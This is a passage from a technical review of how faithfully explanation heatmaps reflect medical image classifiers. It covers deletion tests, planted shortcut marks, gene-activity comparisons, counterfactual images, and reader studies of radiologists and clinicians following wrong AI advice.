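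Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the evaluation protocol. Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that the kind of replacement mattered much more for whether a method beat chance than for which methods came first. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places with every kind of replacement, and they swapped places by margins well within the measurement uncertainty. Choosing between deletion and insertion, or between the whole curve and its first 30%, also made little difference to the leaders. Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better).

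An attention map is the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each one. To make the comparison fairer, the study's researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes. Its deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for attention from the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from information about the class. The same may be true of the methods that beat attention on tissue slides. That would help explain attention's poor results, but the lack of class information would still be a limitation, because a pathologist who wants to know why the model chose "tumour" needs a map for that class.

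The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the methods might rank differently on a more accurate model. The researchers argue that an explanation should be faithful to a weak model too, which is reasonable because developers need to understand a model that makes mistakes just as much as an accurate one.

A change in training can also be hard to interpret when tests disagree. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 images from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a version that rewards the network when its Grad-CAM maps move with the image as it is flipped or cropped.

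| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest point lies on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Consistent maps |
| Share of attribution on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Consistent maps |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Consistent maps |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Ordinary training |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

Overlap with the tumour improved clearly, but each of the three faithfulness tests gave a different result. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreements instead of selecting the favourable result. The two rows of curves also come from different networks. If one network stays more confident when large parts of an image are missing, its insertion and deletion areas will both be larger, whatever the maps look like, and both areas are larger for one of the networks here. Deleting regions in random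 order on each network would have shown how much of the difference came from the network.

Slide models don't need a replacement for removed patches, because software can leave the patches out. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also trained their models on partial slides, using samples of 2,048 patches. But those samples were presumably random. Late in a patch-flipping run, the model may receive only dead tissue or only the densest tumour, and few real slides look like that. Leaving patches out can therefore still produce unrealistic inputs, though the problem is milder than with black squares.

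### What a test can establish

A deletion or randomisation test can show that a plausible map is wrong about the model. In the breast study's malignant example, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist would have had little reason to prefer one to another. Yet across the test set, their deletion areas ranged from near the best result to much closer to chance. Visual inspection also would not have revealed that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout did about equally well, because their maps of scans without lesions looked noticeably different.

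Patch flipping also works on individual slides and needs no labels, so a laboratory could run it on its own model with slides from its own scanner, including slides not yet diagnosed. The best explanation method varies with the model and the task, so running this test locally is safer than relying on a published ranking. The test should always include a random order, and trying more than one way of removing image parts would show whether the conclusion depends on the removal method.

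A good result shows that the highlighted regions affect the prediction, but not whether they should. In the hypothetical dye deposit example, a map highlighting the dye would pass the test.

Experts still have to judge the highlighted regions, but Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that the technical test should come first. The test result affects how developers should interpret an expert's objection. If a pathologist objects to the tissue highlighted by a map that failed the test, the fault may be only in the map. If the map passed under several protocols, the same objection is evidence that the model itself relies on the wrong tissue, and it gives the developers a specific region to investigate.

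## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Deletion tests compare a map with the model's behaviour, but the result can depend on how the researchers remove parts of the image. Researchers can instead set up a problem whose answer they control, by adding a mark to the images of one class, choosing a prediction target that depends on one organ, or measuring the relevant quantity separately at each point in the tissue. None of these designs requires an expert's opinion about what the model should use.

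### Planted marks on tissue slides

In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues at the drug company Roche (2024) tested whether attention maps can reveal a shortcut. They used 399 slides of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer metastases. They altered patches on the cancer slides only, by adding text, blurring the patch or drawing a red line like a pen mark. In some experiments they altered a varying share of the patches on every cancer slide, and in others half the patches on a varying share of the cancer slides.

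The models generally became more accurate as the number of altered patches grew, so they were using the marks. The researchers then ran each test slide with and without marks and kept the slides on which the marks changed the prediction, because the marks must have mattered there. A slide passed if altered patches were more common among the 20% of patches with the highest attention than on the slide as a whole.

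As the marks became more common, more slides passed, and adding the marks changed the attention weights more. But the threshold for passing is lenient. A slide with 1,000 patches, half of them altered, passes if at least 101 of the 200 patches with the most attention are altered. A random ranking would meet that threshold almost half the time. Under the published formula, a slide cannot pass if all its patches are altered.

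This test was also easy for attention maps because the marks always counted as evidence for cancer, so the result is compatible with their poor performance in patch flipping.

In a further experiment, Albuquerque and colleagues weakened a real signal. Nuclei vary more in size on slides with breast cancer than on slides of healthy lymph nodes. They removed patches with large nuclei from the cancer slides until the two groups had similar variation. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of patches at random. This suggests that the models used nuclear size or something correlated with it, although removing these patches probably also removed much of the tumour.

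### Maps that highlight marks the model ignores

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used photographs of cats and dogs to test whether a map that highlights a planted mark shows that the method has found the shortcut. They trained one set of models on photographs in which a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For a second set, half of each class had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. A third set was trained without watermarks.

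The first set had learned the shortcut. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92 when the watermark was informative and 0.79 when it was not. The second set scored about 0.89 in both cases. If maps reveal what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out much more for the first set.

The attribution given to the watermark hardly depended on whether the watermark had been informative in training. With all three sets of models, pixels in the watermarked area received roughly twice as much attribution as the average pixel. Across the five explanation methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which had no access to any model, also highlighted the watermark.

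One reason may be that several methods multiply by the pixel's value when they calculate attribution. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that bright pixels had low values. For two of the methods, the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area, although the pictures looked the same. On a stained slide, where empty glass is bright and nuclei are dark, a similar effect could shift attribution towards the background.

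The researchers did not test Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, and they discarded the signs of the scores. A signed map might have distinguished a watermark that always pushed the prediction towards "dog" from one that pushed it either way. The models that had never seen a watermark also became less accurate when one appeared, so some of their attribution to the watermark may have been faithful. The models trained with an uninformative watermark are therefore the better comparison.

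Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had found a similar problem with medical images. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and put a hospital tag on the images of one age group. They counted a model as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that group, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They did the same with photographs of dog breeds. The table gives the similarity between each method's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical:

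| Task | Method | Model relies on the tag | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Bone age | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Dog breed | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breed | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Dog breed | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps distinguished the two kinds of model to some extent on the X-rays but barely on the dog images, where the sound model's gradient maps looked more like the ideal map than the faulty model's did. A reviewer who saw only one model's maps would have raised many false alarms.

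A test with planted marks therefore needs a control model that has seen the mark but has no reason to use it. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits models for named concepts instead of drawing a map, includes such a comparison, using skin-cancer classifiers and an inserted microscope artefact. Both a clean model and an affected one registered the artefact in their early layers, but the importance score rose with the model's reliance on it and stayed near zero for concepts the model had not learned.

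### Synthetic mammograms

Lago and colleagues applied their criteria for explanations to 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. They trained a detector on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on lesions with a radius of 5 mm to make the task harder. They compared Eigen-CAM with Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network to measure how much each contributes to the prediction.

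To test consistency, they changed the simulated radiation dose and rotated the images. The maps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy remained stable. To test plausibility, they measured the maps' overlap with the lesion, and Ablation-CAM did significantly better than Eigen-CAM. This is unsurprising, since the pattern Eigen-CAM displays need not affect the prediction. Ablation-CAM also did better on fidelity, which they tested by randomising layers of the network and by masking the most highlighted region. They did not test usefulness.

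One of their examples of high fidelity is doubtful. When they masked the most highlighted region, the map changed a lot but the prediction stayed the same. They took the change in the map as a sign of fidelity. But the unchanged prediction shows that the region was not necessary for it, so the map that ranked this region first may well have been wrong.

Lago and colleagues recommend applying the criteria in a fixed order, with plausibility before fidelity, and dropping explanations that do badly before involving clinicians. Under this procedure, a developer could discard the one map that revealed a classifier's fault. They come close to identifying this problem when they describe a flawed classifier that relies on patient information printed in the background. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the text and score low on plausibility.

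### Brain scans with a built-in answer

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, constructed the prediction targets instead of altering the images. They used MRI scans from about 45,000 UK Biobank participants. An initial comparison showed why they wanted a known answer. They applied several methods to one model that estimates age from brain scans, and compared multiple sclerosis patients with healthy people. The fluid-filled ventricles mattered more in the patients according to layer-wise relevance propagation, but less according to SmoothGrad.

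A target such as the volume of the hippocampus would be unreliable for this test, because the sizes of brain structures are correlated and a model could estimate it from other structures. The researchers therefore measured other parts of the brain, extracted the main patterns of shared variation, and subtracted what those patterns predicted about the target. The remainder depends mostly on local anatomy. When they erased the target region from the scans, the models' accuracy fell to about zero.

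They used four kinds of target:

| Target | What the map should highlight |
|---|---|
| Corrected size, thickness or brightness of one region | That region |
| "Artificial disease", defined by a high value in one region and a low value in another | Both regions |
| Amount of white matter damage | The person's own lesions, as outlined by software |
| Age | Regions that earlier research links to ageing |

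The last is only a plausibility check, as the researchers point out.

Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, two of the most popular methods in brain imaging, did badly. Grad-CAM produced diffuse maps that often missed the target region, even when the target was the thickness of a single fold of the brain. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave sharper maps but regularly highlighted regions unrelated to the target. SmoothGrad was accurate across the tasks, although its maps needed smoothing and a cut-off to be readable.

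The order was reversed on everyday photographs, where Grad-CAM and relevance propagation did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues conclude that methods developed on photographs, where objects have clear edges, do not automatically transfer to brain scans. The simplest version of relevance propagation performed well, so they do not blame the method itself. They suspect that its more elaborate rules, often chosen because they give attractive results on photographs, pull the scores towards high-contrast borders such as the edges of the ventricles. This would also help explain why the method performed well on tissue slides, where it scored whole patches instead of individual points.

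The right answer may be less certain than it seems, however. If a person's hippocampus measures 4.2 ml and the volume predicted from the rest of the brain is 4.0 ml, the corrected target is the difference, 0.2 ml. A model can predict this difference better by estimating both volumes, and the second estimate comes from outside the hippocampus. Erasing the hippocampus would still reduce accuracy to zero, because the correction removes any direct correlation between the target and the rest of the brain. Statisticians use the term suppressors for features that improve a prediction without being correlated with the target themselves. Siegel and colleagues discuss suppressors as a problem for real data, but their own correction could create them too. If so, some of the colour outside the target region was legitimate. Suppressors are a weaker explanation for Grad-CAM's failures, since it often missed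 the target region altogether.

### Comparing a map with gene activity

For some targets, researchers can measure the answer in the tissue itself. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues did this with spatial transcriptomics, which records gene activity at many points across a tissue section. They divided slides from four breast cancers into blocks of up to 10 × 10 patches. They then trained a transformer on three of the slides to predict a gene's total activity in each block, without information about where in the block the gene was active. Finally, they made maps for the fourth slide and correlated the patch scores with the measured activity.

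For the gene *FASN*, relevance propagation, integrated gradients and single-patch prediction reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For *ERBB2*, they reached 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, about 0.3 on a third and about 0.15 on the fourth. Attention was consistently worse for both genes.

This test is attractive because no pathologist could draw the activity of *FASN* by eye, but it is small, and the researchers present it as a proof of concept. They chose the two genes partly because a model could predict them well. A good correlation also does not prove that the model recognised anything specific to the gene. Many genes are more active where tumour cells are dense, so a map of cell density might correlate well with all of them. Correlating the *FASN* map with the activity of unrelated genes would show how specific it is.

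The same researchers used maps to investigate how a model predicts infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) from slides of head and neck cancer. Here nobody knew the answer in advance, but they replaced visual impressions with measurements. They took the 10% of patches with the highest relevance scores on each HPV-positive slide, used software to identify the cells in them, and grouped the slides by the types of cell and their location:

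| Group | Content of the highest-scoring patches | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many immune cells inside the tumour (44% of cells) | A known sign of HPV |
| 2 | Many immune cells outside the tumour | The model may have recognised the tonsil |
| 3 | Mostly tumour cells (74%), few immune cells | Unclear; five slides lacked the usual signs of HPV |
| 4 | None of these features stood out | Unknown |

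One other slide fitted none of the groups. Every slide in group 2 came from the tonsil, where HPV-related tumours are common. A pathologist who saw immune cells highlighted on one of these maps might have approved it, since immune cells are a recognised sign of HPV. The researchers noticed the pattern only when they compared slides and looked up where each tumour came from. It is still unclear whether the model uses the location as a shortcut. A next step would be to check whether it wrongly reports HPV in uninfected tonsil tumours.

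### Changing an image until the prediction flips

Counterfactual images show how a cell would have to change in appearance for the model to choose another class. They can reveal which property of a highlighted area mattered, such as its shape, texture or brightness.

Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, combined such images with explanation maps. Their most interesting data were electron microscope images of synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, from the brain of a fruit fly. A network can tell from an image which of six chemical messengers a synapse releases, but human experts cannot. Expert annotation is therefore impossible. The method works as follows:

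1. For two classes, A and B, train a generator that converts images of A into images of B and back, changing as little as possible.
2. Convert a real image of A, and keep the result only if the classifier gives B a probability of at least 0.8.
3. Apply an explanation method to the pair, using one image as the baseline for the other, so that the scores concern the differences between them.
4. Copy the highest-scoring pixels from the real image into the converted one, and run the classifier on this hybrid.
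5. Repeat with larger and larger areas, and record how quickly the prediction returns to A.

If *x<sub>C</sub>* is the converted image, *x<sub>H</sub>*(*m*) is the hybrid with a fraction *m* of its pixels copied back, and *f<sub>A</sub>* is the probability of class A, the score for the map is the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{DAC}=\int_0^1\big[f_A(x_H(m))-f_A(x_C)\big]\,dm$$

Suppose the classifier gives A a probability of 0.95 for the real image and 0.05 for the converted one. If copying 5% of the pixels back from the real image raises the probability to 0.85, those pixels are almost sufficient to restore the original prediction. The replacement comes from a realistic image of the same synapse, so the hybrid should look more natural than an image with a black square.

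These are the average scores for the synapses. DeepLift is a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image:

| Method | Usual version | Version using the image pair |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Input times gradient | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Random maps scored 0.41, so ordinary Grad-CAM was worse than chance. Subtracting one image from the other scored 0.63, better than any method in its usual version, so much of the improvement comes from having both images. The comparison also favours the new versions, because the test is about why the model chose A over B, and the usual versions had no information about B.

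In some pairs, the decisive change was a slight difference in brightness in the gap between the two nerve cells. A biologist can look for this difference in other images, which is harder to do when the explanation is only a coloured area on a map.

Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. It needs a generator for every pair of classes, or 15 for six messengers, and the classes have to look fairly similar. It cannot explain images that the generator fails to convert. Generators also tend not to capture all the variety in their training data, so they may miss features that the classifier uses.

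DiffEx (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025), a method developed for microscope images, looks for several separate ways to change a classifier's prediction. An encoder first compresses each image into a list of numbers and adds the classifier's score. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, learns to rebuild the image from this code, with a penalty if the classifier scores the rebuilt image differently. Next, DiffEx searches for directions in the code that produce distinct kinds of change and ranks them by how much they alter the classifier's output. It then moves an image along the top-ranked directions, and the viewer names what has changed.

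The researchers tested the method on drugs with known effects. For breast cancer cells treated with latrunculin B, which kills many of them, one direction removed the cytoplasm and all but one nucleus. Another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept nuclei, and a third moved the nuclei closer together and dimmed the red stain. For cells treated with nocodazole, the top direction scattered the Golgi apparatus, a structure that processes proteins. This is the drug's known effect, which can be hard to see in ordinary images.

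These results are encouraging, but Bourou and colleagues already knew what to look for when they described the changes. In a stronger test, biologists would name the changes without knowing the drug, and researchers would check their answers against measurements. The measurements also need care, because the paper reports a larger Golgi area for untreated cells in the text but for treated cells in the figure caption.

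Counterfactual images can also be convincing without being faithful. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish generated retinal images from real ones. This is evidence that the images are realistic, but not that the changes in them are what changed the classifier's output. The hybrid test is one way to check that.

### Can people find a hidden shortcut?

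In most of these tests, software compares the map with an answer the researchers know, but a reviewer in a hospital does not know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues studied reviewing without that knowledge with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants assessed a dog-breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted signal. The researchers warned only one group about this possibility.

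Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for the influence of named concepts, the most influential training images, or predictions alone. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
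| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model was the one that received a warning and saw named concepts. The maps helped a little, since people who saw them rated the faulty model a point lower than people who saw only predictions. But they still rated it 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily go ahead with a model that received that rating from its reviewers.

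The participants were not clinicians, and the images were not medical. A pathologist would probably recognise a pen mark as irrelevant more quickly than a layperson would notice an odd tag on a photograph of a dog. But medical images also contain more features that a specialist could explain away. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts, but it proposes a computed measure, which does not replace a study of reviewers.

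*RoentMod* (2025) notes that finding shortcuts with explanation maps requires experts to review large sets of images by hand, and instead uses edited chest X-rays to look for them. If an edit that should be irrelevant changes the prediction, the developers have found a problem without having to interpret a map.

### Shortcuts without a location

Most planted signals are small, distinct and confined to one place, which makes them easy to show on a map. Real shortcuts in pathology often have none of these properties. For example, a difference in stain between laboratories affects the whole slide.

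An explanation map has no good way to show a stain difference that affects the whole image. Even a perfectly faithful map could be nearly uniform, and scaling it to its own range would create a misleading pattern. The usual scores don't help either, because when the relevant region is the whole image, the share of attribution inside it is 100% for every map. A method can therefore highlight every planted square and still fail to reveal a stain difference.

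The available experiments support this concern. Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blur in images, and every map method they tested did poorly at revealing it, even though the blur was confined to the background. Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole photographs. Models that had learned to associate dark images with animals and bright ones with vehicles had an area under the curve of 0.97 when that association held and 0.64 when it did not. This was a much stronger shortcut than the watermark. Yet for most methods, the attribution to lightness depended on how bright the test image was and differed little between models that had learned the shortcut and models that had not.

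Researchers have begun to adapt their tests. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes a colour cast over the image among its planted shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) objects that most analyses examine maps one at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Its method looks for correlations across many maps instead, but still searches for regions of the image.

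Developers who suspect that a model relies on stain colour can change the colour directly and check whether the predictions change. Generated image pairs may help when nobody suspects this, because a converted slide that comes out bluer all over shows the shortcut in a way that an explanation map cannot. Pathologists may still miss the change, since they are used to ignoring small differences in stain.

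## How maps affect clinicians when the model is wrong

A clinician reading a scan usually sees one prediction and one map, and cannot easily tell whether the prediction is right. Developers often offer the map as a safeguard, reasoning that when the model is wrong, the map will highlight an unexpected area and the clinician will notice. This can work only if maps of wrong predictions look different from maps of right ones, and if clinicians act on the difference.

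### Whether wrong predictions have odd-looking maps

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tests the first condition on a large scale. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They tested both models on 25,554 X-rays from that center, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a possible finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings the models reported were false positives, so a usable warning would have been valuable.

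The researchers summarised each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, *E* is 1.6, a typical value for the convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps. If errors came from text markers or the edges of the image, wrong findings should have a lower *E* than correct ones.

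The table shows how well *E* separated the convolutional network's correct findings from its wrong ones. The first two columns of figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and the cut-off for reporting the finding. The last column is the change when the researchers added *E* to an error detector that already used confidence and the agreement between predictions for the X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted this detector on NIH patients.

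| Test site | Map alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the map alone scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it changed the detector's score by at most 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

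In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps carried some information, but adding them made the detector worse. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often at the same level of confidence, so the detector had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, whereas in Hanoi it was a sign that a finding was correct. Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings at each site, because within individual findings the maps were close to uninformative at both. A doctor's rule of thumb about which maps to trust could fail in the same way when the doctor moves to another hospital.

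The network's confidence was more useful than the concentration of its maps for filtering out false positives. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by map concentration raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The researchers' explanation is that a confident false positive needs strong evidence, and this evidence usually lies in the chest too. For networks that average their last feature maps before a final linear layer, map and score are even more closely tied. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the cells of the map *M* add up to a multiple of the class score *z*, apart from a constant *b*:

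$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW(z-b)$$

*H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, if the score is 3 above the constant, the cells add up to 300, whether or not the patient has the disease. The map shows where the evidence behind the score lies, but it does not provide an independent check of that evidence.

But *E* is a crude summary. A map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the lesion, and a radiologist would see the difference. The study involved no readers, so it is stronger evidence against a simple automatic check than against the maps helping radiologists. The maps also contained some information about findings the models had missed, but mainly after the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from the new site. Clinicians wouldn't normally see a map for a finding the model had not reported.

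Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, make the ability to warn a formal requirement. They based their five criteria partly on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons assessed a prototype for grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They then applied the criteria to 16 common heatmap methods on two tasks that combine several kinds of image of the same patient:

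| Criterion | What it requires | Result for the 16 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Clinicians can read the explanation without technical knowledge | Met |
| Clinical relevance | The explanation fits the way clinicians reason | Partly met |
| Truthfulness | The explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction | Not met |
| Informative plausibility | Plausible explanations accompany right predictions, and implausible ones accompany wrong predictions | Not met |
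| Computational efficiency | The explanation arrives within a tolerable time | Mostly met |

A map's plausibility is informative only if maps look sensible more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. If 70% of its maps look sensible whether the prediction is right or wrong, a sensible-looking map leaves the chance of a correct prediction at 80%. If 80% of the maps look sensible when the model is right and only 30% when it is wrong, the chance rises to 64 in 70, or 91%. Experts who review only correct predictions cannot tell which of these situations applies.

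Jin and colleagues put truthfulness first. Without it, doctors may reject correct advice because of a bad map, and developers may select methods that make wrong predictions look convincing. But a truthful method can still fail the next criterion if the model relies on the right tissue and misclassifies it, as apparently happened on some slides in the Barrett's oesophagus study. A map that shows only where the evidence is cannot reveal this kind of error.

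### Altered advice in mammography

The most encouraging result for heatmaps comes from a single-centre reader study, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The recommendations resembled BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion in breast imaging. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category, a change that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes as plausible but not obviously wrong.

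Half of the altered recommendations appeared before the radiologist had made a decision. The others appeared after a first decision, which the radiologist could then revise. The table shows how often the radiologists followed the wrong advice:

| When the advice appeared | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

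Heatmaps may have caused this drop, but the order of the sessions could also explain it, because the heatmap session came last. By then, each radiologist had read the same mammograms twice and had worked with a system that gave bad advice on almost a third of them. AuntMinnieEurope reports a gap of at least a month between sessions, which would limit memory of individual images but do less to reduce general wariness of the system or practice at rejecting its suggestions. The radiologists had not begun to reject everything, since their accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% in the heatmap session, compared with 86.2% in the unaided one. Practice could still account for part of both improvements. Giving half of the radiologists the heatmap session before the session with advice alone would have separated the two effects.

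The way the researchers created the errors is another problem. Published descriptions of the study mention changes to the recommendations but not to the heatmaps. If the heatmaps stayed the same, they still explained the model's original output. Suppose the model rates a mass as suspicious and Grad-CAM highlights it, then the researchers lower the displayed category to "probably benign" but leave the mass bright red. The radiologist has a good reason to doubt the advice, because the heatmap comes from a prediction that contradicts it.

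There is no such clue when the model itself misclassifies the mass as benign tissue, because the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation. The study may therefore measure how well radiologists notice a conflict between a heatmap and an altered label. This skill is useful but matters less in a clinic, where nobody changes the labels. Testing radiologists on the model's own mistakes, with the heatmaps it produced for them, would settle the question.

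Both estimates suggest that heatmaps lowered the odds of following wrong advice, but the true uncertainty is probably larger than either interval indicates. The counts for advice shown first give an odds ratio of about 0.38, with a rough 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.62. The researchers' adjusted odds ratio is 0.56, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.71. The adjusted interval is only about half as wide on a logarithmic scale, although repeated decisions by six people should make the estimate less certain. The adjusted analysis may have included more cases than the altered ones.

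### The model's own mistakes

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) avoided both problems by using a model's real mistakes and randomising the order of the displays for each participant. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the model's suggested finding alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The researchers selected the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. All the suggestions came from the same image classifier, although participants believed they were using four different systems.

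Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating concerns the X-ray, not faithfulness to the model. The researchers then split the explanations at the median rating, which gave four combinations:

| Suggestion | Explanation | Name in the paper | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Lower-rated | Revealing | A wrong suggestion of a collapsed lung, which participants could detect more easily |
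| Wrong | Higher-rated | Misleading | A wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lung, which participants tended to accept |
| Right | Lower-rated | Confusing | A correct suggestion of aspiration, which participants tended to doubt |
| Right | Higher-rated | Convincing | A correct suggestion of pneumonia, which most participants accepted |

Explanations generally helped when their quality matched that of the suggestion, as in the revealing and convincing cases. Calculated from the published differences, predicted accuracy in these matched cases was about 77% with either no explanation or text alone, 79% with a heatmap and 84% with both. In mismatched cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and the combination by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). A high-quality explanation was therefore harmful when the suggestion was wrong.

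Across all cases, the four displays did not differ significantly. Whether heatmaps help therefore depends on how often their quality matches that of the prediction. If the gain of about 2 points and the loss of 4.9 points both compare heatmaps with no explanation, heatmaps would break even if the two matched in roughly 70% to 75% of cases. This range is rough because both estimates are uncertain, and the paper gives the gain from the combined display as 6.3 points in one passage and 4.3 in another. Kayser and colleagues also selected cases to cover the whole range of explanation quality, so their sample does not show how often heatmap and prediction quality match in practice. The three-site X-ray study gives little reason to expect that they reliably do.

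When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points more accurate with heatmaps, and 7.3 points more accurate with both together, than with text alone. These results show that text was riskier than heatmaps, but not that heatmaps were safer than the suggestion alone. Participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time when they saw text and 63.8% of the time, on average, with the other displays. Agreeing more readily helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps.

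General distrust of heatmaps may explain part of the contrast. Participants ranked the heatmap system last and estimated it to be 17% less accurate on average than the text system, although the two were equally accurate. Someone who distrusts a system will follow fewer of its suggestions, both right and wrong. Participants also took slightly longer with heatmaps, averaging 39.6 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 with the suggestion alone.

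### A shortcut in plain view

A heatmap should be most useful when the model relies on a shortcut. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, using written cases of patients with respiratory failure. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. All of them saw predictions from a standard model and from systematically biased models. About half, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

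With the standard model, predictions and heatmaps together raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with working without AI. The biased models caused a "serious decline in performance", according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from this decline, even though the maps pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

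This result is a warning about the invented slide, where the map that highlighted only the dye deposit seemed the most useful to a pathologist. A clinician may see such a map and still follow the model's advice. Colour over a rib does not show that the model is responding to bone density, which it may treat as a sign of age. The viewer has to work this out, and on a chest X-ray the ribs lie over the lungs, where she expects colour anyway. A pathologist would probably find a blot of dye easier to dismiss, but if the model relied on the shade of a stain, the map would colour ordinary nuclei, which is closer to the problem these clinicians faced.

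The experiment also shows why it is not enough to measure the benefit of heatmaps only with an accurate model. A hospital that tested only the standard model could have seen the gain in accuracy and concluded that its clinicians were using the explanations well.

### False confirmation in pathology

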